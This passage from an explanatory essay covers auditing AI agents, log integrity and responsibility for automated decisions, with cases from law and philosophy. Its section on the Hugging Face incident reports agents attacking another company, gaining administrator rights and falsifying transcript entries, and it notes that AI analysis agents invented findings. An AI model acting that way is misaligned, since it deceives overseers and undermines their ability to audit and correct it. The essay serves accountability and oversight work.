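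Some of the records may also belong to another company. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the error occurred in an earlier step, whose logs someone else may control.

### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent system must meet before anyone can audit its actions properly:

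- **Action recoverability:** the log contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct each one. An entry that reads "database command sent" would not be enough at the shop.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log also contains retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. A deletion looks different if a safety rule had blocked the agent's first attempt.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can determine from the log whether the agent followed a given rule.
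- **Responsibility attribution:** the log connects the action to everyone in the chain, from the user through any other agents to the tool.
- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor can detect whether anyone changed the log.

They propose measures for each condition, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of rules that an auditor can check from it. An auditor checking a rule against a log may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. Suppose the shop logs all 1,000 of its agents' deletions, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor cannot tell from it whether a person approved any given deletion beforehand, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

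Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of log integrity. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's text. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash. Level 3 therefore adds digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced the log. Signatures protect the log from the shop's own staff only if those staff cannot use the signing key.

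A signed log can still be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that recorded the contents of public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would be evidence only about the part the software had read.

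Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools, which appear to come from their own research group. One tool found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. This evidence is indirect because it measures weak security rather than missing records.

A second tool checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so 200 calls would take less than two extra seconds. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only the agent that made each call, not the full chain of delegation.

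The third tool hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote it. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22 to 24 per cent of the time. The shop would have to install the tool before an incident, and the tool could not show whether an agent had broken a rule.

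These results suggest that good logging is practical, but they do not show how often companies lack it. Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is persuasive if accountability means explaining and correcting a decision, but a court can order a company to pay for damage even when its logs are missing.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

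After the refunds fail, the engineer might ask the agent why it deleted the table, and it might answer that a note described the table as unused. The model generates this answer as new text in response to her question. The answer is not a record of the computation that led to the deletion, and the model could produce an equally fluent one if no such note existed.

An auditor can still use the agent's explanation as a lead. The explanation has independent support if the recorded inputs contain the note, and is probably wrong if they don't. Financial auditors treat people's explanations the same way. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* puts an agent's own narrative in the lowest of its four grades of evidence, below logs that the provider controls.

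Anthropic designed its automatic check with the same problem in mind. According to Anthropic, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent writes about those commands. Otherwise the agent could lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the command.

Reasoning that an agent writes down while it works is somewhat better evidence than a later explanation, because the auditor can compare it with what the agent did next. But the written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the result.

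### Why more AI auditors may not help

The shop could have other AI agents check the coding agent's log but, like the manufacturer's agents, they may share a flaw if they run on the same model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions a group of *n* auditors provides:

*n*ₑff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

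Here *ρ* is the correlation between the auditors' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more never raises that number above two.

This is a model, not a measurement of real audits. It assumes that every pair of auditors is equally correlated, and someone has to choose that correlation, *ρ*. The paper cites an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families gave the equivalent of about two independent votes, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.44. Those judges scored pieces of text, so the figure may not apply to audits. If it does, buying models from different vendors helps less than a company might hope.

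The paper also calculates that an internal team with a same-family AI auditor would find and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. This calculation assumes that 90 per cent of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. If the share were 46 per cent, the result would be about 31 per cent.

The practical advice is sound even if the numbers are uncertain. At the shop, a short fixed-rule program would have caught the error without an AI model by comparing the database address in each deletion command with the addresses the agent had permission to change. A person could make the same comparison, although people and AI models may struggle with the same difficult cases.

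The protocol built on this model grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: how independent the auditor is from the organisation, how different the auditor's software is from the agent's, and how well the evidence resists alteration. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would therefore score 0 if the auditor used the agent's own model to check the agent's own reports, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor. This stops an organisation from using high grades on two scales to hide a serious weakness on the third. But the scales measure different things, and according to the paper, equal grades on them are not necessarily comparable.

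### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

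METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources: a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn little from such a set about agents that took no part. After they raised this kind of limitation, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message channel. The investigators already had some of these.

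OpenAI controlled access throughout. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine. Redwood Research lists other questions outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands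 by its findings.

To test whether their records were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of those agents' activity in the channel. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

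It was harder to establish whether the records were intact. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious cases. They saw no sign that an agent had successfully deleted or rewritten a log afterwards, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored them. METR considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered before then.

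METR is also cautious about its account of what the agents were thinking, because the investigators could not read most of the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average were 5 million, one person would need about 250 hours to read a single transcript and more than 160 working years to read them all. The investigators used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. One of these missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

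About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the analysis had the shared-model problem. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately misled it. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

This investigation would score at most 1 on the three-scale protocol because it relied on logs that OpenAI controlled. That grade seems too harsh, since the investigators could compare messages with transcripts, got a broader set of records when they asked, and published findings that embarrassed the company. But they depended on OpenAI's cooperation for all of this, whereas US air-accident investigators can demand records by law. METR has called for independent investigations that also examine the causes of an incident, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks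 or months, according to The Decoder.

### How much to record

The Hugging Face records suggest that reading fuller logs costs far more than storing them. A transcript of 5 million tokens takes up roughly 20 megabytes, so 1,000 of them would fit on a cheap memory card. The shop should therefore put the authority, command, result and approval of each action in separate fields that ordinary software can search, rather than leave them in a long transcript.

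Privacy is a stronger objection. A full record of the shop's agents would include customers' addresses and complaints, and perhaps employees' private messages. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an audit trail meant to protect people can become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered trails, access that depends on a person's role, disclosure of only the relevant parts, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The experts proposed these measures at a workshop and did not test them.

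For example, the shop could keep a short entry about each action for two years, with the time, the command, the rule and the approver, but no customer data. It could store the full contents separately for 90 days, or longer if someone reports a problem. The short entry would contain a hash of the full contents, so an auditor could confirm that nobody had changed them. The shop could also delete a customer's data without breaking the chain of entries. But a hash does not always hide the original data, because someone could calculate the hash of every possible date of birth and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the data before it calculates the hash.

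After 90 days, an auditor could still establish that the agent deleted a table in the wrong database and that the engineer approved the deletion within four seconds. But the shop would have deleted the agent's inputs by then, so the auditor could no longer check whether a note had described the table as unused. The shop could avoid this by keeping the inputs longer when an agent takes an irreversible action. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions as apparently irreversible, so this exception would add little personal data to the archive.

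## Who answers for a decision that no person made

A complete log can show how a decision came about without settling who should answer for it. Suppose the bank sends most loan refusals automatically, an officer handles only the exceptions, and nobody opens the plumber's file before her refusal goes out. Philosophers have debated for more than twenty years whether anyone is responsible for such a decision.

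### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

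A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. In a footnote, he considers having an expert verify every output, but objects that nobody would need the machine if enough experts were available. This objection is too strong, because checking a decision can take less work than making it.

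The argument fits the plumber's loan poorly. Her bank's software does not change between updates, so the provider and the bank can test it. The bank can also foresee refusals like hers without predicting which applicants will be refused. If the software wrongly refuses 50 of 10,000 applicants a month, the bank can expect about 50 more next month, and it can reduce that number by sending more applications to an officer. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. In the plumber's case, the decision to use the software in this way is the main issue.

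### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that systems that do not learn can cause gaps too. Robodebt, with its fixed rules, supports the second point. All four gaps could arise over a refused loan:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame because nobody intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The officer never saw the plumber's file, and the provider's engineers may not have known that their software misread incomes like hers.
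- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to others, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. An officer who takes the plumber's phone call is in this position if his screen shows only "decline".
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Discretion moves from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work is harder to scrutinise. This would apply if the lender were a state bank.
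- An active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. The bank's credit manager might track losses on bad loans and never ask how many good applicants the software turns away.

Finding someone to blame can still leave a decision unexplained. If the manager ignored three complaints about irregular incomes last month, he deserves some of the blame, but the officer still cannot tell the plumber why the bank refused her. The plumber may care more about getting an explanation and a new decision than about whether anyone is guilty.

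### Critics of the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such systems create a responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with those who want to stop using them and with those who want to bridge the gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. The plumber can still complain to the bank, ask for reasons and demand that it change its software, but this helps her only if the bank has to respond.

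Another reply is that society already accepts some harm for which nobody is to blame. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that a bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller accept such harm if the risk is as low as technically feasible, both in total and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI.

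The requirement to limit each person's risk is still useful in the loan case. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and 32 of the 50 wrong refusals are theirs. Wrong refusals then affect 0.5 per cent of all applicants, but 8 per cent of the self-employed and about 0.2 per cent of everyone else. A bank that reported only the average could not use this argument to excuse refusing the plumber.

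Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. In his example, a careful lorry driver who accidentally kills a child deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. It would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. Likewise, the provider's engineers, its testers and the bank's managers could all owe the plumber an answer.

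Kiener separates answering for a decision from being guilty of it, which makes his view easier to apply than Matthias's. But the answer he requires can be as short as "I did my best and failed." Twelve people could each tell the plumber this, and she would still have no loan. He also distinguishes the duty to answer from legal liability, so it does not settle who pays her. The critics are right that the bank cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software, but someone still has to decide which of the many contributors must act.

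### Blame for the person nearest the machine

People looking for someone to blame may choose the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had mostly been monitoring the autopilot and suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

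Responsibility was less clear-cut in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not classified her correctly, and Uber had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control over the car, so it was reasonable to blame her for not watching the road, but it was less reasonable to prosecute her alone when Uber's design choices had also contributed to the crash.

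The bank could create a crumple zone by requiring an officer to confirm every refusal and giving him only a minute for each. His name would then be on the plumber's refusal. Jenkins and colleagues say effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. An officer who had all of these and enough time, but ignored a bank statement on his screen, deserves blame. If he lacked any of them, the people who designed his job deserve more of the blame.

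### The problem of many hands

Sometimes a decision is wrong even though no single person made a serious mistake. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can make the problem worse, because data pass through more organisations and a wrong result may be the sum of several minor contributions.

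Suppose the plumber earns an average of €3,200 a month, and the bank requires €2,750. A data service misses some of her invoices, which lowers the figure by 5 per cent. The provider's model deducts 10 per cent because her income is irregular, and the bank's settings deduct another 5 per cent as a safety margin. The software calculates her income as 3,200 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ €2,599 and refuses her, although each adjustment is small.

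Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, grade such contributions with an established measure of causal responsibility. If an outcome would have changed only if *k* other contributions had changed as well, the degree of responsibility is:

1 / (*k* + 1)

Without the provider's deduction, the figure would have been €2,888 and the plumber would have passed, so the provider's degree is 1. Removing only the data service's error gives €2,736, which is still too low, and removing only the bank's margin gives the same figure. Removing both gives €2,880, which is enough to pass, so the data service and the bank each have a degree of 1/2. The degrees are not shares of a total, so they don't have to add up to one. They also don't measure fault, since the provider's deduction may have been prudent and the data service's omission careless.

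Du and Chen designed their method for groups of AI agents and machines that sign every message. It cannot account for influence outside those records, such as a manager telling staff in a corridor to keep refusals high. Ordinary logs are even harder to use. In an earlier benchmark they cite, the best methods based on AI judges identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 per cent of the time, and the step where it went wrong only 14.2 per cent of the time.

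### What each party could control, know and prove

The provider controlled how the model treated irregular incomes. It could have found the error rate for self-employed applicants by testing, but it may not know which applications the bank sends to an officer. It can prove what it tested and which version it supplied. The case against it is strong if it never tested irregular incomes, but much weaker if it instructed the bank to have a person check them.

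The bank, as deployer, chose the tool, the income requirement and the conditions for human review. It knows its customers, receives their complaints and, with a suitable contract, can obtain the logs. Most importantly, only the bank can reopen the plumber's application. It should therefore be the first to answer to her, even if it can later recover the cost from the provider.

The manager of the lending department controlled the officer's caseload and could propose changes to the settings. He could have learned about the errors from complaints or a sample of refusals. Emails and minutes can prove what he knew. If his staff asked to review all self-employed applicants and he declined because he didn't want to hire two more officers, he is probably the person most open to blame.

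The officer could have suspended the whole system, but he had no reason to, because the dashboard showed nothing unusual. He can prove how he handled the exceptions, but perhaps not that he was watching the other cases. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for a file that the bank's rules kept from him.

The auditor had no control over the loan. It chose which refusals to test and what to write in its report, and its working papers should show both. Even if it carelessly left out self-employed applicants, that omission may not have affected the plumber. Du and Chen, following negligence law, separate duty, breach, causation and harm. If the bank refused the plumber in January and the auditor reported in March, the auditor may have breached a duty without causing her refusal.

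### Missing records, missing duties and missing enforcement

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the general idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about misaligned control. When choosing a remedy, it also helps to ask whether the obstacle to holding someone responsible is factual, legal or practical.

A gap of fact exists if nobody can reconstruct what happened, for instance because the bank deleted the log. The plumber may then be unable to prove her case even if she has a valid legal claim. Better records would close this gap.

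A gap of law exists if the facts are clear but nobody had a relevant duty, so more logging would not close it. The bank might admit that its software misread her income and still owe her nothing for the jobs she lost, because banks usually have no general duty to lend. A gap can also arise when laws assign duties in a way that does not fit how the decision was made. Jenkins and colleagues point out that existing rules give duties to particular roles, such as provider and deployer, which do not map neatly onto a workflow in which an AI agent uses tools and data from many companies.

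A gap of practice exists when there is a duty but nobody enforces it. Suppose the plumber is entitled to an explanation and the bank ignores her letter. If she lost €3,000 of work and a lawyer would cost €8,000, she is unlikely to sue. Uber kept two drivers waiting for months even after they had won in court. Regulators, or claimants who sue together, can close this gap if they have the money and the will to act.

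### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for advice from its website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website said that the airline did not give this discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

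Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It therefore held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

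The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or who had built it. But Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and the airline's website contradicted the chatbot, whereas the plumber has only a refusal letter, and the evidence that the refusal was wrong is on the bank's computers. The law on misleading statements also doesn't cover a simple refusal. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is a good answer to any company that blames its software.

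### Naming a senior person

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, makes named individuals answerable for parts of a business. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

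In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier adequately. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that relies on a provider's assurances about its scoring software could make a similar mistake.

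Senior managers can change caseloads, budgets and suppliers, which loan officers cannot, so the objection that the regime just moves the crumple zone from loan officers to senior managers is only partly right. A better objection is that requiring "reasonable steps" encourages managers to collect paperwork that protects them. A manager could commission a certificate and training records without testing whether officers catch errors. The fine also came five years after the failure, and a fine does not compensate customers.

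*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can close a responsibility gap just by declaring that they take responsibility. A manager who does so gives the plumber someone to question, but gains no knowledge of the model and no power to correct it. American executives who certify their companies' accounts face the same difficulty. The bank should therefore name someone who already controls the process and give that person the test results.

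### Easier proof against producers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. As Jenkins and colleagues note, it makes clear that software, including AI, can be a product, and that its producer can be liable for it without being at fault. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

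These rules work well when facts are missing, because a producer that keeps poor records can no longer rely on the victim's lack of evidence. The claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and courts can protect confidential information. These safeguards address producers' objections that they may have to pay for harm they didn't cause and reveal trade secrets in court.

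The Directive would probably not help the plumber, because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as missed jobs. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use it. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed making fault-based claims easier to prove, which might have helped in more cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough without changes in how people work. Even after a successful claim, the bank's officers would still have to learn to recognise a misread income.

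### Dividing duties by contract

The bank and the provider can agree in advance who keeps the logs, who tests each update and who pays when the software fails. Jenkins and colleagues want such agreements to state what each party controls and when duties to monitor, intervene or compensate pass from one to another. For the loan, the contract could require the provider to report the software's error rate for self-employed applicants and the bank to stop automatic refusals if that rate exceeds 1 per cent.

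A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the stronger one may push the risk onto the other. Suppose a bank's contract limits its provider's liability to €100,000, and a faulty update causes losses of €500 each to 2,000 applicants. If the law entitles the applicants to compensation, the bank bears €900,000 of the €1 million. That is acceptable as long as the bank pays the applicants first and argues with the provider afterwards, rather than sending them to a provider with which they have no contract.

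### Who answers for a wrong audit

An auditor can do the job and still reach a wrong conclusion, because even a random sample may happen to contain no mistaken refusals. The job is to draw the sample at random, assess the files properly and report the uncertainty. An auditor who tested only salaried applicants and described the result as valid for everyone has failed to do it.

The bank can sue a careless auditor under their contract, but outsiders would find it harder to sue. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audited accounts to buy its shares. The plumber's case would be weaker still, since she never read the audit report and probably didn't know it existed. Her best hope is that a regulator or professional body supervises the auditor. Two American states passed laws on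 such supervision in 2026.

California's law requires people who carry out certain AI audits to register with a state agency from 1 January 2029. It applies to auditors who work for others and assess controls over AI that are necessary for compliance with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and examine both the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls.

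| Subject | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| Registration | Auditors register with a state agency, which publishes the information they provide on their qualifications and methods | Developers file disclosure statements |
| Independence | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgement; no audits of the auditor's own work | Independent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
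| Who receives the report | The audited organisation | State authorities; the public gets a summary and a redacted version |
| Sanctions | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General or another authority | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |

The Illinois entries on financial interests and publication come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, so they are less certain than the rest.

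California's independence rules let auditors apply for a job with the audited organisation as soon as they finish the audit. An earlier draft barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law only forbids individuals to seek or negotiate for one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the organisation has a reason to be lenient. Supporters of the weaker rule could reply that few people have the necessary skills and that a long ban would discourage them from auditing. The law also bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility as the organisation's employee in the previous 12 months.

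California's rules on evidence are stronger. The law, as published by CalMatters, requires the report to describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. Auditors must also keep their supporting documents for ten years. The EU's AI Act lets some companies delete logs after six months, so if Europe had a similar rule for auditors, an auditor might still have evidence that the bank had deleted. Licensed accountants can meet California's rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

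Neither law provides compensation for people harmed by a wrong audit. The Illinois law gives individuals no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In California, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, but the auditor doesn't have to share the audit report with anyone except the organisation it audited. A borrower in the plumber's position might therefore never see the evidence she needs to complain.
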